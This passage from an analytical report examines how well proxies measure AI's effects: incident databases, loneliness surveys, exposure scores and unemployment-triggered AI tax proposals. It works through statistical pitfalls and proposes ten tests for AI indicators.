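The filters also let some harms through more often than others. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user is likely to get through, while a biased decision by a welfare agency's software may go unnoticed even by the person it affects. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that volunteers submit only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media, and that almost all of these come from English-language sources. In another database, AIAAIC, 47% of entries concerned the United States and 6% concerned China, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). These shares are not reliable estimates of how often AI fails in one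 country relative to the other.

Press attention also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that as AI use grows, public interest brings in more incident reports, so harm appears to rise with use. But journalists may lose interest in failures that have become routine. The paper suggests that under-reporting is probably the larger problem. If so, a flat incident count could hide growing harm.

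Databases also disagree about what counts as one incident. If a chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to 1,000 people, a database could record one incident or 1,000. AIAAIC lists "incidents" separately from broader "issues", and its scope includes job displacement and misleading marketing. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reports that AIAAIC had 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024, so including the issues would raise the total by 41%. Counting news stories instead doesn't help, because *From Incidents to Insights* found that the number of stories attached to an incident often depended on a single volunteer. One volunteer described stopping when time ran out.

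An incident count is more informative when researchers divide it by use. If incidents rise by half while use triples, the risk per use has halved, though the total harm is still 50% higher. Regulators need the risk per use to decide whether a product is safe, but the total matters more to a hospital treating the victims. The right unit of use depends on the product, such as kilometres for self-driving cars or conversations for chatbots. Company rankings mean little without this adjustment for use. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, linked more of them to OpenAI than to any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, but both companies also have a huge number of users.

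### When a law changes the count

New reporting laws will make incident counts harder to compare over time. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

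Suppose developers have 50 critical incidents every year and the press learns of 10. A new law then leads developers to report 40, including 8 that the press already knew about. A database that combined both sources would go from 10 incidents to 42, even though the actual number stayed at 50. The Census Bureau caused the same kind of break in its adoption figures when it changed its question about AI.

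The count could keep changing after the first year, because a developer whose revenue passes $500 million comes under the New York law even if it hasn't become more dangerous. A 72-hour deadline may also lead developers to report events before learning that they were harmless, and developers may report the same event to both states. Databases can limit these problems by recording when each event happened, merging duplicates and counting legally required reports separately from press reports.

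Having two separate sources would also make it possible to estimate how many incidents both had missed. In the example, developers reported 8 of the 10 incidents in the press. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the total is

40 / 0.8 = 50

which is correct. The method fails if press coverage makes a developer more likely to report, and it probably does, because leaving out an incident that is already in the newspapers would be risky. If developers reported all 10, the estimate would be only 40. The result is therefore better read as a minimum.

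### Loneliness among people with AI friends

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, gives the sample as more than 16,000, while Antipov (2026), in *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*, gives it as 15,925. The third of respondents who had used AI as a companion reported more loneliness than the rest. Gallup warned that the findings could not show whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains the link.

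Loneliness could produce the whole pattern by itself. Suppose 30% of young people are lonely, and that half of the lonely and 26% of the others try an AI companion. About 33% then use one, as in the survey. Among these users, the lonely share is

(0.3 × 0.5) / 0.33 = 45%

compared with 22% among non-users, even though the companions have had no effect. If the companions cured a fifth of their lonely users, 36% of users would still be lonely, and AI would look harmful while it was helping.

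A third factor could also contribute to the link between having an AI friend and being lonely. Young people with no trusted adult outside the family were more likely to have no strong friendships of any kind, and they may also be more likely to turn to a chatbot. Frankness could matter too, since someone who admits to having an AI friend may find it easier to admit to being lonely.

Survey answers are also hard to compare across countries. Almost half of Australians with AI companions rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. Australians may have better experiences, or they may give higher ratings to everything. Translations of "companion" and "lonely" can also differ in strength, and people in some countries may be more ashamed to admit loneliness. Survey researchers can test for such differences by asking people in each country to rate the same short description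 of a lonely person. If Poles and Australians rate that person differently, their answers about themselves are not directly comparable.

### What experiments add

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 on the study's measure, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the 14-day group resumed using AI. The 14-day group also met more people in person and spent more time socialising.

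The trial is much better evidence of cause than the Gallup survey, but the effect is uncertain. The p-values imply margins of error of about ±0.09 and ±0.13, so the true effects could be close to zero, and the apparent growth after the trial could be chance. Participants also knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, which may have influenced their answers about loneliness. The finding about time spent with others is useful because that outcome is more concrete, though it may also be self-reported.

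The trial did not test AI companions, and 84% of participants used AI most often for productivity. Some said that without AI they had asked other people for help. An experiment at the University of British Columbia tested conversation more directly. According to Antipov, talking with peers reduced students' loneliness by about 9%, and talking with a chatbot by about 2%. The chatbot could still make students lonelier indirectly if it took up time they would have spent with friends.

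Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI linked heavy chatbot use to greater loneliness, according to the Center for Digital Thriving's *Three for Thriving*. Such a link has the same possible explanations as Gallup's unless researchers assign how much each person uses a chatbot. Surveying the same people repeatedly would help show whether loneliness or AI use came first. It would not establish the cause, because someone who loses a friend could turn to a chatbot one month and become lonelier the next.

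To learn whether AI companions cause loneliness, researchers could take a group of young people who don't yet use one, offer one to a random half, and record how much time everyone spends with other people over the next year. But a government that tracked only companion use could miss the effect that Zhao and colleagues found. They cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. A student who asks ChatGPT for help with an essay instead of asking a classmate would not appear in any count of AI friendships.

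## What the cases share and the tests an AI indicator should pass

In each of the nine cases in the table below, the proxy was useful under some conditions but misleading when something other than its target changed.

| Proxy | Target | Ground truth | What changed | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night lights | Economic output | National and regional accounts | Satellites, size of area, type of work, street lamps | Growth too high after electrification, too low after a switch to LEDs |
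| Daytime satellite images | Household wealth | Surveys and censuses | Country, year, season | Poor places look too rich and rich places too poor |
| Phone records | Which people are poor | Household surveys | Phone habits, how similar the households are | Misses many poor people, especially those without phones |
| Satellite predictions in a trial | Effect of a programme on poverty | Surveys within the trial | Poverty rate, or the images themselves | Effect too small, or too large if the programme alters the image directly |
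| Exposure scores | Jobs that AI will change | None yet | The model doing the rating | Unknown |
| AI usage records | AI use across the workforce | Worker surveys, only partly linked to usage | Customers and products | Too high for programmers, too low for manual workers |
| Payroll records and layoff announcements | Jobs lost to AI | None yet | Interest rates, remote work, the reasons employers give | Payroll gap possibly too large, layoff count wrong in either direction |
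| Adoption rates, code and test scores | Gain in output | Finished products that people use | Survey wording, value of each line of code | Usually too high |
| Incident counts and loneliness surveys | Harm from AI | Fixed samples of organisations, randomised trials | Search effort, reporting rules, who uses AI | Too high when more people look, too low where nobody reports |

Researchers can check a wealth map by interviewing families, but for most of the AI proxies the ground truth is missing or incomplete, which limits the errors they can correct. They can use a calibration sample to undo the shrinkage in satellite predictions, but they can't correct an exposure score in the same way without knowing which jobs AI has changed.

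Rankings remained more reliable than levels in both satellite maps and exposure scores. Conversion rates were unreliable outside the setting they came from, both when economists borrowed an elasticity for India's night lights and when they borrowed a ratio from a European survey of AI use.

### Where the comparison with poverty maps fails

AI alters the instruments that track it, whereas a family that buys a refrigerator does not alter the satellite that photographs its roof. AI models now rate occupations, classify chatbot conversations, write the code that companies count and find the security flaws that catalogues list. If a program that searches the news for AI incidents finds 60% of them, and a better model then finds 90%, the count rises by half even though the number of incidents is the same.

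AI is also reaching the surveys that supply ground truth. The Population Reference Bureau reports that the DHS programme is developing AI tools to draft country reports and to turn raw survey data into public datasets. In a test, a draft report on Lesotho was 86% accurate when compared with the real one. Errors in the data tool could change the ground truth, while drafting errors would affect only the write-up.

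Each of the several definitions of poverty comes with a questionnaire, but the definitions of "jobs lost to AI" do not. A firm of 100 people might adopt AI, leave ten departing workers unreplaced, create four new posts, and cut the hours of 20 other workers by a quarter. It would have made no layoffs, closed ten posts, lost six jobs overall, and lost the equivalent of 11 full-time workers (10 + 20 × 0.25 − 4). All four figures are correct, but none of them shows whether AI was the reason. A fifth definition would count an automated task as a lost job, but Palagashvili told a US Senate committee that it should not count as one.

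Economists could compare electrified villages with villages that had no electricity. Few workplaces are similarly unaffected by AI, because even a firm that never buys it competes with firms that do. Suppose firms that adopt AI win customers from their rivals and expand their staff by 2%, while the rivals shrink theirs by 4%. If the two groups started with the same number of workers, total employment has fallen by 1%, but comparing the groups suggests that AI raises employment by 6%.

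Private ownership of data separates AI from the other cases only in degree, because phone companies also owned the records in Togo. But AI companies sell the product whose effects their records measure, and future taxes may depend on the results. They can also stop publishing when it no longer suits them, as Goldschlag warns about private data in general. In its Economic Policy Framework, Anthropic (2026) accepts that one company's data is incomplete and calls for reporting requirements that would cover AI companies, including itself.

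### Ten tests

An analyst can apply these tests in order before an indicator guides a decision.

1. Name the target and the decision. "AI's impact on work" is too vague to check. "Call-centre posts that closed because of AI last year, to decide where to offer retraining" is specific enough. Sri Lanka's asset index shows the risk of a loose target, since it missed 8 of the 25 divisions that were poorest by consumption.
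2. Gather ground truth where and when officials will use the proxy. Togo's phone model found more poor people when the researchers trained it on a fresh survey instead of one from two years earlier.
3. Hold out whole regions, occupations, platforms or later periods. Random splits flattered the satellite maps. An indicator built from Claude records should have to predict what happens among users of another product.
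4. Test changes as well as levels. Older satellite models could map Malawi's wealth in one year and still be close to guessing about how it had changed over a decade.
5. Measure error at the threshold and by group. An African wealth model with an R² of 0.75 still put a fifth of poor neighbourhoods above the poverty line. For an AI indicator, the useful figure is the share of wrong decisions among borderline cases, calculated separately for groups such as young workers.
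6. Swap the instrument. The analyst repeats the work with another AI model, survey or company's data that seemed equally reasonable at the start. Average exposure ranged from 14% to 51% when researchers changed only the model doing the rating.
7. Test rival causes. This means listing what else could move the indicator and finding cases where AI and the rival come apart, such as bank tellers, who are exposed to AI but can't easily work from home.
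8. Check for gaming. The analyst should ask who gains from moving the number and how much effort it would take. A direct check is to pay a small group to move it, as researchers did with phone users in Kenya.
9. Run old and new versions side by side. The Census Bureau's two AI series don't join because it changed the question without an overlap.
10. Set dates for recalibration. A phone-based model in Haiti lost about a third of its modest accuracy in two years. AI products change faster than that, so a major new product or price cut should bring the date forward.

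An indicator can fail a test and still be good enough for some purposes. Exposure scores fail the sixth test as a measure of how many jobs are at risk, but their broad rankings can help a labour ministry choose which occupations to survey. The decision named in the first test determines which of the other tests matter. Testing rival causes is most important for a government that wants to charge AI companies for the damage, and much less important for one that wants to support everyone out of work.

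### Policies that would act on an indicator

Several American proposals would start or expand a policy when an indicator crosses a threshold. *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) describes a draft by Senator Brian Schatz that would trigger an automatic government-wide response if national unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two consecutive quarters. Anthropic suggests three stages, at unemployment of about 5%, about 10% and above any historical peak. The first would include training grants and investment accounts, the second longer unemployment benefits, and the third possibly a basic income or new taxes.

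These triggers measure unemployment from any cause. Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress, proposed one that refers to AI directly. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) quotes a policy memo under which payments would begin when AI "meaningfully displaces American workers". Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* gives more specific triggers for an AI Dividend: a sustained fall in the share of people working or seeking work, squeezed wages in affected sectors, or fast AI-driven productivity growth without matching job growth. These AI-specific triggers are closer to what the policy is meant to respond to, but they are harder to measure. Someone must decide which sectors are "affected", probably with exposure scores, and how much of any productivity growth came from AI.

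The most detailed proposal is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a House bill that Representative Greg Casar introduced on 6 August 2026. It would tax large AI companies and spend the money on creating jobs in areas such as child care and housing. Companies would pay either 2% of the value of the tokens (small units of text) their models process or 3% of their revenue from AI services, whichever is higher (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Both rates would rise if unemployment exceeded 5%. According to PRIA's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the unemployment measure is U-4, which also counts people who have given up looking for work because they believe there are no jobs for them.

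### Testing the tax that rises with unemployment

The bill combines two decisions, how much to spend on jobs and how much to tax AI companies. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) says the rate rises so that the programme can grow with the need for jobs. U-4 is a reasonable measure of that need but a poor measure of how much AI companies have contributed to it.

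US unemployment was above 5% for about seven years after the 2008 financial crisis and again for more than a year from April 2020. The bill's formula would have raised the tax on AI companies in both periods, although AI caused neither slump. The formula could also miss job losses that AI does cause. If AI kept 500,000 young people out of work, unemployment would rise by only 0.3 percentage points in a labour force of about 170 million, and it would not rise at all if they stayed in education or accepted worse jobs instead. The payroll study found this kind of concentrated job loss at firms where total employment was growing.

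Measurement error matters less here than under a fixed trigger. The survey behind the unemployment rate, the Current Population Survey, is now small enough that fewer than 50 answers can move the rate by 0.1 points, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) told Congress in a report on modernising the survey. The arithmetic is simple. A tenth of a percent of the labour force is about 170,000 people, and each respondent stands for about 3,500 people:

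170,000 / 3,500 ≈ 49

If the tax rate rises smoothly, a 0.1-point error changes the tax only slightly. Under Schatz's rule, the same error could decide whether the whole response begins, though requiring two consecutive quarters gives some protection against a single bad reading.

Replacing U-4 with another official measure could change the result. Weekly claims for unemployment benefits are a natural alternative, but Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that claims in 2026 have not risen along with unemployment. A trigger based on claims could therefore fail to activate while more people were out of work. California's tracker of claims by AI exposure has the same weakness. Equitable Growth notes that the tracker shows more claims from highly exposed workers who are well educated, work in technology or work in San Francisco, but it omits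 people who never claim.

AI companies can't easily change the unemployment rate, so the trigger is hard to game, but the tax base is easier to game. An opinion article in The American Prospect points out that AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers, which makes tokens practical to tax. But a company that uses its own model internally has no sale price to report, and one that sells to an affiliate can choose a low price. The bill addresses this by using the market value of tokens, including for deals between related companies, and charging the higher of the two amounts.

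The survey is also about to change. The Bureau plans to let people answer online, and they may describe their job search differently on a screen than to an interviewer. If this alone raised measured unemployment from 5.0% to 5.3%, AI companies would pay more tax even though actual unemployment hadn't changed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics therefore wants to run the new version alongside the old for about 18 months, with 45,000 households a month, as it did before its last major redesign in 1994. The parallel survey could detect a difference of 0.25 percentage points within two months. The modernisation plan, including this survey, would cost about $60 million a year.

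The bill therefore works well as a way to pay for jobs in a downturn but badly as a charge for damage done by AI. Serena Booth, a computer scientist who supports it, argues in the sponsors' press release that the tax will raise little if predictions of mass job loss are wrong. That does not follow, because revenue depends on AI sales, which could grow quickly without eliminating any jobs. Congress could fix this by tying spending to unemployment and setting the tax rate separately. It would also have to decide what it wants to achieve and what a tax can do toward that goal, questions that two Brookings economists quoted in Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* raise about any AI tax.

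### When most alarms are false

A government might prefer a trigger for each region, since AI will probably affect some places before others. Suppose a country has 1,000 regions and AI has caused serious job losses in 50 of them, or 5%. An indicator correctly flags 90% of the affected regions and correctly clears 90% of the rest. It flags 45 affected regions, but it also flags 95 of the 950 unaffected ones. The chance that an alarm is right is

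0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 45 / 140 = 32%

This follows from Bayes' rule, as did the earlier point that a dim village is less likely to be poor in a richer region. The next table shows how the result depends on the share of regions affected and on how often the indicator correctly leaves unaffected regions unflagged. In every case, the indicator flags 90% of affected regions.

| Regions truly affected | Alarms that are right, if it clears 90% of the others | Alarms that are right, if it clears 99% of the others |
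|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 48% |
| 5% | 32% | 83% |
| 20% | 69% | 96% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |

An indicator can therefore be unreliable early, when warnings would be most useful, and become reliable only after the damage has spread. Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few affected regions. If the indicator flagged all 50 affected regions but still wrongly flagged 95 others, only 34% of its alarms would be correct.

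A second indicator with the same accuracy would reduce the share of false alarms if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. Of the 140 flagged regions, it would also flag about 40 of the 45 affected ones and 10 of the other 95, so about four in five of the regions flagged by both would be affected. But two indicators that both depend on exposure scores would tend to be wrong about the same regions. Similarly, waiting for a second quarter removes random errors but not lasting ones, such as those caused by a slump in an office-heavy region that has nothing to do with AI.

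The alarms can still be useful in total. An official who knows the error rates can apply the conversion from the village example to the 14% of regions flagged:

(0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 5%

This gives the correct national share even though two-thirds of the individual alarms are wrong. Both calculations need recently measured error rates, and no AI indicator of job loss yet has the ground truth needed to calculate them.

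### The cost of waiting

Demanding reliable evidence can also do harm, because people may lose their homes while statisticians improve a survey. Evermore (2026) argues in *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* that governments can act without knowing how much work AI will displace or how fast. Benefits that reach people quickly would help in any recession, so the case for repairing them doesn't depend on an AI indicator. Anthropic notes that the US programme for extending unemployment benefits, which dates from 1970, can trigger late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Another US Senate bill, which is not specific to AI, would extend benefits in any state where unemployment averaged at least 5.5% over three months.

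A weak proxy can also be better than none, as phone records were in Togo's poorest cantons. A proxy should be compared with whatever the government would otherwise do. A retraining fund that allocated money based on Claude conversations could do worse than one with no AI data, because it would send so much money to programmers.

How much evidence a government needs depends on what it plans to do. Let B be the net benefit of acting in an affected region, C the cost of acting in an unaffected one, and p the chance that an alarm is right. Acting is worthwhile on average if

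p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

Let p be the probability that an alarm is right. If acting on a wrong alarm loses as much as acting on a right one gains, p must be above 50%, and an indicator whose alarms are right 32% of the time is not good enough. But if the action is to send interviewers, which loses 1 if the alarm is wrong and gains 20 if it is right, p only needs to exceed 1/21, or about 5%. The same alarm can therefore justify a survey even if it doesn't justify a permanent programme.

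Governments can also act in stages. Suppose a full programme costs $10 million per region, and a survey that correctly shows whether AI has caused serious job losses costs $200,000. The table compares three responses to the 140 alarms.

| Response | Total cost | Programme money spent in unaffected regions | Help for affected regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full programme in every flagged region | $1,400 million | $950 million | At once |
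| Survey first, then the full programme where needed | $478 million | None | After the survey |
| $1 million each at once, then a survey, then the rest where needed | $573 million | $95 million | Partly at once |

Surveying first saves $922 million, or about $20 million for each of the 45 affected regions. Starting everywhere at once is better only if the delay would do more harm than that in each of them, assuming the money spent elsewhere does no good. The staged version costs $95 million more than surveying first and gets some help to people immediately. None of the three options reaches the five affected regions that the indicator missed, so regions should be able to request a survey even when the indicator hasn't raised an alarm.

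Some policies are easier to reverse than others. Longer unemployment benefits can end when the job market recovers, and Anthropic cites research finding that past extensions did little to discourage people from looking for work. A false alarm would therefore cost mostly money. Rules that slow firms' use of AI could be harder to undo if business moved abroad in the meantime, and Anthropic would consider them only at around 10% unemployment. Anthropic has an interest in a high threshold because such rules would restrict it.

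Staging does not suit every policy. Anthropic wants to give people investment accounts before disruption is visible because the money needs years to grow, so an indicator of job loss could not trigger them in time. Anthropic also warns that some support suited to a temporary shock could make a permanent fall in the demand for labour harder to manage. An unemployment rate of 10% could occur in either case, so a government would need to follow displaced workers over time to see whether they were finding new jobs.

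### The shrinking supply of ground truth

All ten tests are easier to pass with good surveys, and many of those surveys are losing funding or respondents. *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* (Jerving, 2026) reports that the American contract for the DHS was worth $236.8 million for 2024 to 2029. Its cancellation halted more than two dozen surveys. The contract averaged about $47 million a year, while the Gates Foundation's rescue grant provides about $13 million. Other donors and the countries surveyed also contribute, but The DHS Program says its interim funding covers only some of its former services. It has also paused revising its core questionnaire, so the surveys will be slower to add questions about new needs.

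The poorest countries have the fewest substitutes for DHS data. PRB reports that DHS data supplied 57% of the information on child deaths in the least developed countries for the United Nations' 2024 population estimates, compared with 16% worldwide. A UN task force plans to propose a long-term solution in March 2027. Until then, researchers in some countries will have to check new satellite maps against old surveys, a comparison in which drift is hardest to detect.

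The United States has far more data, but the quality is slipping. Response rates in the Current Population Survey have fallen from the low 90s to the upper 60s over 15 years. The sample is the same size as in 1981, although the population has grown by 61%. The survey now needs two months to detect a 0.18-point change in unemployment, which it could detect within one month twenty years ago. The Center for American Progress notes that unemployment figures for Black, Asian and Hispanic people are unavailable in several states because the sample includes too few of them, so those states could not check whether a trigger worked equally well for these groups. Response rates have also fallen in the government's monthly payroll survey, according to Manning and Mance's *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics*.

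The agencies have fewer people to fix these problems. *2026 Midyear Update* (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026) found that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had 1,846 employees in July 2026, about 20% fewer than in 2024. The Bureau has started hiring again, but the administration has proposed further budget cuts for most statistical agencies and wants to move the Bureau to the Commerce Department.

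Political pressure is another risk for any policy that depends on an official number. In August 2025 President Trump fired the Bureau's head and claimed that its jobs figures were "rigged". *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) uses the rise in economic uncertainty that followed to estimate that public trust in the Bureau's data is worth about $25 for every $1 of its budget. The estimate is rough and comes from a single event, but it would have to be about 25 times too high for the benefit to fall below the cost.

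Several bills in Congress aim to improve data on AI. A bipartisan bill would add AI questions to federal surveys, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). Casar's bill would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year from 2027 to 2031 to study AI's effects on work, including lower pay and shorter hours. Under the U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, companies that develop or use AI would instead disclose workforce data voluntarily. Companies with good news would be the most likely to take part, so their reports would be weak ground truth. Osmonbekov describes another bill that would require large employers to disclose AI-related layoffs. That would reduce the selection problem, but employers would still decide for themselves which layoffs were due to AI.

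Goldschlag's most useful proposal would rely less on employers' opinions. The Census Bureau already receives records of hires, departures and earnings from state unemployment insurance systems, covering millions of workers. He suggests adding each person's occupation, taken from tax returns or reported by employers, as Washington State already requires, and linking the records to firms' survey answers about AI. Researchers could then see whether firms that adopt AI hire fewer young programmers than similar firms that don't, which neither the payroll data nor the online résumés could show on a large scale.

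The linked records would have gaps, because only 10 to 15% of firms answer the Census Bureau's fortnightly survey. Firms that adopt AI may also have been growing or shrinking before they adopted it, and the employment figures appear about nine months late. A separate national directory of new hires could shorten the delay, because employers must report each hire to their state within 20 days. Young people's employment fell mainly because firms hired less, so those reports could provide an early sign of job loss that layoff notices would miss.
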